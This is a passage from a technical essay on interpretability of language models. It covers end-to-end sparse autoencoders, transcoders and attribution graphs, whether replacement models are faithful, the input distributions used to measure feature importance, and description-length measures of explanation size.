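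In the river example, the halfway element produces $(b/2,\ b/2)$ in the next layer, where the model has $(b,\ 0)$, a squared error of 0.5. Penalising this error pushes the element back towards $b$, but not all the way. A slight tilt towards $c$ reduces the sparsity loss in proportion to the tilt, while the error grows only with the tilt's square. If $\beta$ is ten times $\lambda$ and the prediction has to stay exact, the best compromise still sends about 2% of the signal through the money direction.

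The later-layer term can also bring back the problem the output loss was meant to solve. Anything in the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a large direction that the model never uses will usually appear in all the later activations. The term then penalises an SAE at every later layer for dropping this direction. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage the SAE to learn features that are less functionally important.

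The unimportant direction that Braun and colleagues found in GPT-2 small shows how much an SAE's features can depend on $\beta$. It was the direction of greatest variance at layer 10. The SAE with the later-layer term reproduced it poorly except at the first token position, with a correlation of 0.26 between input and output at the other positions. Replacing this component at those other positions with its value from another text changed the model's output by a KL divergence of only 0.01. The local SAE had a cluster of 593 elements pointing partly away from this direction, while the SAE with the later-layer term had two. Braun and colleagues wanted their method to leave out such directions, but they had set $\beta$ to 0.05 at layer 10, compared with 2.5 at layers 2 and 6. With a larger $\beta$, the SAE might have kept the direction.

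Finally, the term can't distinguish between the two dictionaries in the earlier example of colours and shapes, because both reconstruct the activation exactly and so produce the same activations in every later layer.

### Goodhart's law

Before 2024, researchers trained SAEs on other objectives and used the increase in cross-entropy loss to evaluate them. Training on the model's output comes close to optimising that measure, so Braun and colleagues consider whether Goodhart's law applies, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, and argue that if this is the aim, it is right to optimise measures of it directly.

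This is a fair answer if the goal is to explain performance. But researchers had also treated a low loss increase as a sign that an SAE had found the network's own features. The output-only SAEs weaken that inference, because they had excellent scores but matched the later layers poorly. The third loss also trains SAEs to match the later layers. For those SAEs, agreement between seeds is the more informative check, because the loss has no term for it.

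### Cheaper training on the output

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) achieved similar gains in cross-entropy with a simpler method. Karvonen trained SAEs on reconstruction in the usual way and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. He kept the reconstruction error in the loss and rescaled the KL term on every batch so that the two had equal weight. On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the added KL term reduced the increase in cross-entropy by 20–50%. The method mostly matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same data in about half the time, though it did worse when only 20 elements could be active at once.

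Local SAEs can need far less compute than end-to-end SAEs when researchers train several together, because only local SAEs can share stored activations. Karvonen estimates that training six end-to-end SAEs at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much compute for running the language model as training six local ones.

He also tried other repairs, such as small trainable adjustments to the language model or to the SAE's output. Each recovered much of the gain, but combining them added little. An adjustment to the SAE restricted to rank 2, which can change each weight matrix along only two directions, captured more than half of the benefit. Since such a small correction recovers so much, a good deal of the lost performance must come from a simple error that many dictionary elements share. This counts against one explanation of the 2024 result, that local SAEs lose so much performance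 because their dictionaries are full of the wrong features.

SAEs with better output scores didn't always do better on other tests. On SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs were better at tracking known concepts with single elements and at changing one fact about a thing (such as a city's location) without changing others, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

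### Transcoders

An SAE describes the vector at one point in the network. To study how an MLP turns one vector into another, researchers can train a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input through a sparse layer. A transcoder uses the same formula as an SAE to compute a prediction $\hat{y}$ from the MLP's input $x$, but training reduces $\|y - \hat{y}\|^2$ plus a sparsity penalty, so the target is the MLP's output $y$ instead of $x$. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues for this change in terms close to Braun and colleagues', saying that SAEs compress activations and don't model what a component does. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), transcoders scored at least as well as SAEs for sparsity, faithfulness and readability on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

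A transcoder is a claim about computation, so it can be wrong even when it correctly gets from $x$ to $y$, if it uses a different mechanism from the model's. Chris Olah of Anthropic thinks the field was slow to notice this problem. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) points out that SAEs don't share it, because an SAE with readable elements is a legitimate description of what an activation contains, even if it is an inconvenient one.

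Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons per number, since $|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on ordinary random inputs finds these units. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed an extra element that was active on that input and produced the layer's whole output for it. The layer has no such unit, but the element makes the transcoder's activations sparser because one active element replaces three.

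In a simplified version, the extra element contributes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ to each of the first three outputs, and no other element is active nearby. On the repeated input, the transcoder correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If we lower $x_1$ to 0.9, the real layer gives 0.9, 1, 1, but the transcoder gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 because all three of its outputs depend on $x_1$.

This suggests penalising differences in how the outputs respond to small changes in the input, as well as differences in the outputs themselves. Training then also compares the Jacobians (the matrices of slopes) of the layer and the transcoder. In Olah's toy model this removed the false element, though it left some of the others slightly inaccurate. He doesn't expect it to be a complete solution. A transcoder could imitate the slopes with elements that are barely active, and superposition may give a real network's Jacobian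 a tail of small terms that isn't worth matching.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers have used transcoders to build a stand-in for a whole language model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature amounts at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

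$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that features at layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error, summed over layers, together with a sparsity penalty. The idea is that a feature which would otherwise have to reappear in layer after layer now needs to appear only once.

Replacing all the MLPs with these reconstructions, while keeping the original attention layers, gives a replacement model. The largest one built for an 18-layer research model chose the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. This was a hard test because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a model that disagrees with the original half the time isn't a safe basis for explaining it. One reason for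 the disagreement is that training used the original model's activations, whereas later layers in the running replacement model receive activations that contain errors from earlier layers.

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. They also add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the real MLP output minus the reconstruction. If the MLP wrote 5 units along some direction and the transcoder wrote 3, the error term adds 2. The corrected model reproduces every activation and output on that prompt exactly.

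This exactness is not evidence that the features are right. The error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026), so a bad transcoder with large error terms would match just as exactly. The error terms are also fixed numbers, so the 2 units would stay the same if the prompt changed, whatever the MLP did.

The local replacement model is the source of the attribution graph, a diagram of how the prompt leads to the output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from a node $s$ to a node $t$ has the strength

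$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths between them. With everything else frozen, these strengths add up to the input of $t$ before its threshold, so the graph divides each feature's activity among its causes. Error terms have no incoming edges, and whatever caused them stays unexplained.

One of the prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter and then through features for saying "DAG". "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which a graph with frozen attention can't show.

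Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph, which typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, so they group similar features by hand to make the simpler diagrams in the paper.

### A graph of the substitute

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an attribution graph explains the replacement model first, and applies to the original model only if the replacement is faithful. They compare this inference to the use of model organisms in biology, where researchers study a convenient animal and draw conclusions about another based on a resemblance they seldom test. A test that only checks whether a transcoder's outputs match the original's can't distinguish between two mechanisms that always give the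 same output.

Anthropic's researchers had said much of this themselves. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the local replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original model despite matching it exactly. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two models respond to perturbations, and report that the effects of perturbing the original were generally consistent with their graphs, with some deviations.

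The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and contains the best-known case. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and the graph shows a "Texas" feature as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed this feature and put one for California in its place, the original model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld accept this kind of test as the best standard available, because a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that then fail to appear. They add that it reduces the problem without removing it, since the features being manipulated still belong to the transcoder. That seems right, because the test shows that something along the "Texas" direction matters to the original model's answer, but not that the graph has the original's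 steps in the right order.

Cross-layer transcoders may misrepresent the order of steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy model built from logical operations, they can rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits with the same behaviour. In some simple cases, the sparsity penalty rewards this. Suppose the inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each 0 or 1. Layer 1 computes $u$, which is 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and layer 2 computes $v$, which is 1 if $u$ and $x_3$ are both 1. A faithful transcoder has a feature for $u$ at layer 1 and a feature for $v$ at layer 2, and both are active when all three inputs are 1.

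Another solution is possible because features can write to later layers. One layer-1 feature is active only when all three inputs are 1, and writes $u$ to layer 1 and $v$ to layer 2. A second is active only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and $x_3$ is 0, and writes only $u$. Together they reproduce both MLP outputs on every input, with at most one feature active. But the replacement's graph has no step from $u$ to $v$. Setting $u$ to zero in the original network makes $v$ zero too, but in the replacement $v$ stays at 1 because nothing there reads $u$.

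In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trace such problems to the choice of architecture. A replacement with wider layers and different nonlinear units can carry out computations that the original can't. They also point out that an attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another, but not the function that connects them, so the graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output. This also applies to the graphs in their own paper.

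### Training transcoders on the output

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also returns to the 2024 paper's question, with different tools. Braun and Lee Sharkey worked on both papers. The newer one mainly presents a method for decomposing a model's weights. To compare this method fairly with transcoders, the researchers trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the KL divergence of the output, using a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

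When transcoders replace all the MLPs at once, each one can receive either the vector from the original model or the vector from the partly replaced model, which includes the errors of earlier transcoders. Researchers can also replace one MLP at a time. If each transcoder had learned to do what its MLP does, the choice among these three conditions would make little difference. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders under each condition, tested them under the others, and measured the increase in cross-entropy loss.

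| Training condition | Tested under the same condition | Tested under another condition |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Inputs with earlier errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| One MLP at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four replaced) |

The large increases in the last column suggest that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. A transcoder trained with earlier errors in its input learns both to imitate its MLP and to correct those errors, so its corrections introduce new errors when the input is clean. The weight decomposition stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all three conditions, although the best transcoders outperformed it in the condition they were trained for. The experiment used one small model, and the researchers who ran it were promoting a competing method. Even so, a tenfold increase from changing only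 the source of the inputs is hard to reconcile with the idea that low output loss means a faithful copy of each MLP.

They also repeated the test with random seeds. For each feature vector in one run, they found the most similar vector in another run, then averaged the cosine similarities, so a score of 1 would mean identical sets. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained to reconstruct MLP outputs and 0.44 when trained on the model's output. Cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 and 0.35. Braun and colleagues had found the same pattern for SAEs in a different model. The weight decomposition, which also trains on the output, scored only about 0.5, so the instability isn't peculiar to transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since a network might have a range of equally good decompositions.

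### Measuring the kinds of agreement separately

If matching outputs can hide different internals, researchers should report output match and internal match separately. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this for adapters, sparse modules that approximate how further training changed a reasoning model's MLPs. The starting model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 39.2% of the time. The adapters lowered this rate to close to the 8.5% achieved by fine-tuning the MLPs directly.

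To compare the models internally, they measured the distance between the two models' hidden states (their internal activations). They also replaced only some of the reasoning model's layers with adapter layers, to test whether the two kinds of layer could work together. When they removed one training term, the bridging loss, the hidden states stayed close to the target's, but the KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially. So even closely matched activations didn't guarantee that the layers were interchangeable. The later-layer loss of 2024 also measures how closely activations match, so it would be useful to add a test with mixed layers.

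Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) separated the kinds of agreement in a different setting in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They asked whether research on open language models can explain closed ones, so their substitutes were whole models not trained to imitate the target. Eleven models answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. The researchers then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far the balance between "yes" and "no" moved. They call this shift the sentence's attribution, which is simpler than an attribution graph.

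Agreement between two models is the squared correlation $r^2$, where 1 means that one model's numbers predict the other's perfectly. Across all pairs, the median was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. Models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, agreement on predictions was 0.66 overall, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that shared a correct answer. Much of the overall agreement came from both models telling true statements from false ones.

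Chlenski and colleagues could also examine the internals of the open models. Deleting a sentence moved the final internal vector by similar distances in different models (median $r^2$ of 0.84), but there was little agreement between models on how closely the movement lined up with the direction that separates "yes" from "no" (0.20). Agreement was highest for the average attention each sentence received (median of 0.90). Yet one model's attention predicted almost nothing about which deletions would change another model's answer (median $r^2$ of about 0.005).

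## On which inputs should importance be measured?

Braun and colleagues' definition measures importance on the training distribution, partly for a practical reason. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are around $10^{47}$ possible ten-token inputs, nearly all of them gibberish. An average that counted them equally would mostly measure how the model handles gibberish. A training distribution gives each input a weight, and researchers can sample from it to estimate importance as a weighted average.

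The other reason is that training changed the weights only in response to errors on these inputs. The network also produces outputs for every other input, but those outputs were never tested during training.

Even for GPT-2 small, OpenAI never released the web pages it used for training, so Braun and colleagues ran their experiments on OpenWebText, a public imitation of that collection.

### Which training distribution?

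Most language models in use today are trained in several stages. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens of text, and fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. The inputs at this last stage include the model's own words, so the distribution of inputs changes as the model learns.

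Pooling data from all the training stages gives almost all the weight to pretraining. Suppose a model saw 10 trillion tokens in pretraining and 1 billion in fine-tuning, and a feature involved in refusing requests is active on 1% of the fine-tuning tokens and nowhere else. In the pooled data, it is active on about one token in a million. Token counts don't reflect how much fine-tuning may have changed the model's behaviour.

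Outside researchers often can't sample any of these stages, because many developers don't disclose their data. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) instead trained SAEs on text that each model generated when given only the marker that begins a text. It compared training texts by how stable the SAEs were between random seeds, measured as the share of dictionary vectors with a close match in a second run. For Pythia 2.8B, this share was 0.29 with the model's own text and between 0.13 and 0.22 with three collections of instructions and answers, which Pythia had not been trained to handle. For Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text was clearly better than only one of the three.

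In all five models that Cho and colleagues tested, SAEs trained on The Pile, a large public text collection, were more stable than SAEs trained on the model's own writing. Stability is weak evidence that a sample resembles the training distribution. A model writing without a prompt may also never produce the kind of text its users type.

Deployment inputs seem the better choice for learning how a model will behave in use. But these inputs aren't available to developers before release, change over time, and sometimes come from people trying to make the model misbehave. They can also differ from the training text in ordinary ways, such as length. Braun and colleagues cite work by Evan Anders and Joseph Bloom, who found that SAE features trained on passages of one length failed to generalise to longer ones. We learn little from a sample of past deployment inputs about a feature that no user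 has yet activated. The training distribution is the natural choice for explaining what training built, and deployment inputs for predicting failures in a product, but the two can rank features very differently.

### A rare feature and a common one

Suppose feature R is active only on code in an obsolete programming language, which accounts for one token in 10 million. When R is active, removing it costs 5 nats (the unit of cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms), which cuts the probability of the actual next token to about 1/150 of its former value. Feature C is active on one token in 100, and removing it costs 0.01 nats, a reduction of about 1%. If removal costs nothing when a feature is inactive, its average importance is

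$$\text{share of tokens on which it is active} \times \text{average cost when active}$$

This gives 0.0000005 nats for R and 0.0001 for C, so C counts 200 times as much. If a bank uses the model to maintain its old software, and R is active on one token in 10, R's average importance rises to 0.5 nats. That is 5,000 times C's average, assuming C's is unchanged. The two features count equally when R is active on one token in 50,000.

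| Measure (in nats) | Feature C | Feature R |
|---|---|---|
| Average, ordinary text | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 |
| Average, the bank's inputs | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Average when active | 0.01 | 5 |
| Worst case | 0.01 | 5 |

Rare features are also hard to measure or learn. An element for R would fail Braun and colleagues' 500,000-token test for live elements about 95% of the time. They trained their SAEs on roughly 410 million tokens, in which R would be active about 41 times and C about 4 million times.

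The worst case is the largest increase in loss on any input. It suits a safety question, where one bad failure may matter more than a million slightly worse predictions. But it can depend on a single strange input. If removing C raised the loss by 8 nats on one garbled web page, C's average would hardly change, but its worst case would exceed R's. Sampling also can't establish a worst case, because the worst input may not be in the sample.

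Conditional importance, the average effect of removing a feature when it is active, is more stable, and researchers can estimate it by searching for inputs that activate R. But it ignores frequency, so a feature active on one document in the whole corpus can rank above one that the model uses in every sentence. Researchers therefore can't use conditional importance alone to choose features for an explanation that has room for only a few.

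There are also measures between the average and the worst case. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, trained SAEs with a tilted loss, which gives extra weight to the inputs with the largest errors. Applied to the costs $c_1, \dots, c_N$ of removing a feature on $N$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t c_j}\right)$$

This is close to the ordinary average when $t$ is near zero, and it approaches the maximum as $t$ grows. On ordinary text, C counts about 7 times as much as R at $t = 1$, but R counts about 11 times as much as C at $t = 2$. The data don't determine which value of $t$ to use.

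It seems best to report how often a feature is active separately from how much it matters when active. The bank can then use its own frequency for R to recompute R's average importance. This works only if R, when active, matters as much on the bank's inputs as on those the researchers tested, and experiments on small models suggest that it often won't.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

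Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new ones, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models had to predict the type of a closing bracket at least 10 positions after its matching bracket had opened. The models' accuracy was perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on new structures, and about 75% on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

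The first layer computed roughly how deep each bracket was, and the second layer's attention head used these depths to find the most recent unclosed bracket. An attention head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier one, and attends most where they match best. Friedman and colleagues collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions along which they varied most. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model's predictions nearly matched the original's on familiar structures but differed considerably on new ones, where the original still got almost everything right.

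The reduced vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the model needed for harder strings. Someone who tested the four-dimensional account only on familiar structures would have thought it nearly complete and would have expected the model to generalise much worse than it did.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, by overstating the original's accuracy. The researchers made the head attend only to the highest-scoring position, whereas the original also spread some attention over other positions. The simplified version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. It wasn't fitted to training data, so such mismatches don't come only from fitting a simplification to a narrow sample.

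Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer models that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement was not visibly lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues to the right bracket. The gap between languages was largest for words repeated from earlier in the function, where simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. That head appeared to belong to an induction circuit like the one described earlier.

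Fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of these gaps. But a method that keeps only the largest directions can still drop a small one that matters, like direction B in the earlier example. Here, the loss would mainly show up on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers studied small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

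### Predicting which rule a model will follow

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs from its internal workings on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to accept or reject strings of round brackets. Two rules gave the right answer for every training string. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The researchers excluded from the training data all strings that satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule, such as `)(()`.

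Every model scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings of the withheld kind, most models fell into two groups, one for each rule. A small third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. This rule would have given the wrong answer for half of the unacceptable training strings, so these models can't have been relying on it for familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Such a suppressed mechanism would have no detectable importance on the training distribution but, unlike the disused bracket feature described earlier, could still determine the output on other inputs.

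To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at where its attention heads attended at the end of each familiar string. They called a position a violation if, by that point, more brackets had closed than opened. In some heads, the amount of attention separated violations from other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the withheld strings, and this held separately for two-layer and three-layer models. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule. Attention patterns on familiar strings also helped predict the rule in models held out from the analysis, beyond what could be predicted from the models' size and training settings.

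The researchers then made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. If the attention patterns had been implementing the nesting rule, this should have made the models worse at following it. It did for models whose heads always attended to violations on the withheld strings. But most of the predictive heads were what Li and colleagues call sign-matching heads, which attend to violations if the string's last position is a violation and to the other positions if it isn't. Making attention uniform in models with these heads made them better at following the nesting rule on the withheld strings.

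The reason may lie in the withheld strings, which all contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the last position is never a violation and a sign-matching head attends away from the positions that break the nesting rule. This does no harm on training strings, because every unacceptable string there also has unequal totals and the model can reject it by counting. The head's presence still predicts the nesting rule, because the head can form only in a model that tracks how many brackets are open at each point, which the nesting rule also requires. Li and colleagues more cautiously conjecture that these heads are either side effects of learning the nesting rule or parts that malfunction on new data.

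Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects in both directions on withheld strings. The two sets of effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Researchers who measured importance only on the training distribution would have judged these patterns nearly irrelevant. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may have backup mechanisms that work well enough on familiar inputs but are unreliable on others.

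They found a similar predictive pattern in 79 models that turned English statements into questions. Turning "The dog that can swim has eaten" into "Has the dog that can swim eaten?" requires moving the main verb's auxiliary, not the first one in the sentence. The training examples fitted both rules. Models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary mostly moved the right word on new sentences, but ablating these heads left the behaviour essentially unchanged.

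A pattern can help predict a model's behaviour without causing it, as a barometer predicts rain. That may be enough for someone who wants to know how the model will treat new inputs. It is less helpful to someone who wants to change the behaviour, since strengthening a sign-matching head could weaken the rule it predicts. Causal evidence can also help with prediction. Li and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others in which features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors on new ones better than features without one. Li and colleagues' own method also needed hundreds of models and a short list of known rules, which nobody has for a large language model.

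### Dictionaries for narrow domains

If a general dictionary misses what matters in one domain, researchers can train another on text from that domain. Muhamed and colleagues note that an SAE may need a billion elements to reliably capture a concept that appears once in every billion tokens. SAEs can also miss much more common concepts. In their largest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all.

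Muhamed and colleagues started with a general SAE for Gemma 2B and about 9,000 tokens of physics text. They used this text to find 13.9 million related tokens in OpenWebText, then trained the SAE further on those. The specialised SAE preserved the model's predictions on physics papers better than one trained further on the general collection, and it captured more rare physics terms. Using a tilted loss also helped with rare concepts, but made control over individual concepts somewhat less precise.

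Training an SAE on narrow text can also make it generalise poorly. Choosing the related text by keywords worked reasonably well on physics papers but much worse on physics questions and answers. Repeated training on the original sample similarly improved results on papers but harmed them on questions and answers. The SAE seems to have learned the style of the papers along with the physics.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) argues that the field should move from general dictionaries to specialised ones, using medicine as the test case. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens. At the same L0, these SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same models, and preserved more of the models' performance. They conclude that a domain-specific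 SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires.

That claim goes too far for this dataset, because about 94% of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance-exam questions. The results may not carry over to a doctor's notes or a patient's message. Specialised dictionaries still make sense where the inputs really are narrow, as with the bank's old code, provided researchers also test them on text in other formats.

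Evidence on how well SAE features generalise is mixed. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), some Gemma 2 features tracked whether a question can be answered across several datasets, but the standard search method failed to pick them out. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that image classifiers built on SAE features generalised better to unfamiliar images than classifiers built on the original activations, except in one type of network. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) cautions that a feature may correctly stay inactive on unfamiliar images merely because it responds to very little, so a low rate of false alarms doesn't show that it detects its concept well.

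### Stating where a claim applies

Joshi and colleagues think interpretability papers should state the conditions under which their findings will transfer. They ask researchers to name the exact quantity they are estimating and the interventions they allow. For feature R, such a claim might be that setting it to zero raises the loss by an average of 5 nats on tokens in the obsolete language, in passages of up to 1,024 tokens. The theory of transportability, a part of causal inference, then addresses which properties of the new setting must match the old for the estimate to hold.

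In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. A common pattern was generalising a finding beyond the single distribution it was tested on. Joshi and colleagues attributed such claims more to loose terminology in a young field than to unreliable results.

Some researchers prefer to judge methods pragmatically, by whether they succeed on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task supports wider use only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass that task but fail elsewhere. Their reply is fair, but a developer who only needs a tool for one fixed set of inputs could reasonably ignore it.

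Biderman and colleagues suggest testing for such alternatives by changing the inputs so that the supposed mechanism would still work but competing shortcuts would fail, then checking whether the explanation still predicts the model's behaviour. New bracket structures are one such change, because finding the most recent unclosed bracket still gives the right answer. The original models passed this test almost perfectly, but the four-dimensional versions did not.

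## How should the length of an explanation be measured?

The number of features that count as important depends partly on how long the explanation may be. An explanation limited to ten elements per token has to leave out features that one limited to a hundred would include. L0, the usual measure of length, ignores the size of the dictionary, so a researcher who minimises L0 alone can end up with a dictionary that explains nothing.

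### A message in two parts

The minimum description length principle holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that lets us write the data down in the fewest bits. Suppose a researcher wants to send a colleague the activations that a model computed on a large body of text. She could send every number. Or she could send a dictionary once and then, for each activation $x_n$, say which elements to add and in what amounts. This is a two-part code, and its total length is

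$$L(\text{dictionary}) + \sum_{n} L(x_n \mid \text{dictionary})$$

A larger dictionary takes more bits to send but may shorten the messages that follow.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied this principle to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*. Because an SAE's reconstruction is inexact, they compared only SAEs that keep either the reconstruction error or the increase in the model's cross-entropy loss below a chosen limit. With a limit on the loss increase, the principle comes close to the goal of Braun and colleagues (2024), a concise explanation that preserves behaviour.

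To count the bits, note that picking out one of $D$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 D$ bits. If $k$ of a dictionary's $D$ elements are active, naming the active set takes

$$\log_2 \binom{D}{k} = \log_2 \frac{D!}{k!\,(D-k)!}$$

Two of the GPT-2 SAEs compared earlier had similar effects on the model's loss. The SAE trained with the later-layer term had about 15,000 live elements, of which about 37 were active on each token. The local SAE had about 26,000 live elements, of which 69 were active on each token.

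| Bits per token | 37 of 15,000 | 69 of 26,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the elements one by one, $k \log_2 D$ | 513 | 1,012 |
| Saving because their order doesn't matter, $\log_2 k!$ | 143 | 326 |
| Naming the set | 370 | 686 |
| Amounts, at 7 bits each | 259 | 483 |
| Total | 629 | 1,169 |

The 7 bits are the precision Ayonrinde and colleagues assume for such SAEs. These totals are on the high side, because a code could give shorter names to elements that are often active. The local SAE's message length and L0 are both 1.86 times the other SAE's. L0 is a good measure of length here because the dictionaries are similar in size, and doubling a dictionary's size adds only about one bit per active element.

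### One element per example

L0 fails badly as a measure of explanation length when the dictionary is extremely large. A dictionary with one element for every activation in the training data would reconstruct each of those activations perfectly with an L0 of 1. The 2024 SAEs were trained on about 410 million tokens, so identifying the right element would take 29 bits, far fewer than 629 bits.

But this dictionary is just a copy of the data. Each of its 410 million vectors has 768 numbers, which take 5,376 bits at 7 bits each. The total is about 5,405 bits per token, slightly more than sending the activations without a dictionary. By contrast, a dictionary of 15,000 elements takes about 81 million bits, or 0.2 bits per token spread over the same text. The copied dictionary is also no use for an activation that wasn't in the training data.

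Ayonrinde and colleagues make a similar comparison using a simpler upper bound on the message, $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$, where $B$ is the number of bits per amount. For a typical GPT-2 SAE, with 25,000 elements and an L0 of 65, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Their extreme case is a dictionary with one element for every possible passage of 128 tokens. They report 13,993 bits for it, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied the 7 bits for the amount by the 1,999 bits for the name instead of adding them. The corrected figure is well below the 5,376 bits for sending an activation directly, so message length alone doesn't rule this dictionary out as firmly as they suggest. The main problem with the dictionary is its size, which is more than $10^{601}$ elements.

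In practice, their method for choosing an SAE counts only the messages. They reason that a dictionary of fixed size adds almost nothing to the description length per token once there is enough data. This shortcut is reasonable unless the dictionary grows with the data, as it does in the extreme case.

### Feature splitting

Feature splitting, such as the local SAE's many elements for "by", is a partial form of the same failure, because each narrower element is a little closer to memorising particular examples. Some splits capture a useful distinction, but others waste space, such as the dozens of elements for the letter "P" in different contexts that Ayonrinde and colleagues mention.

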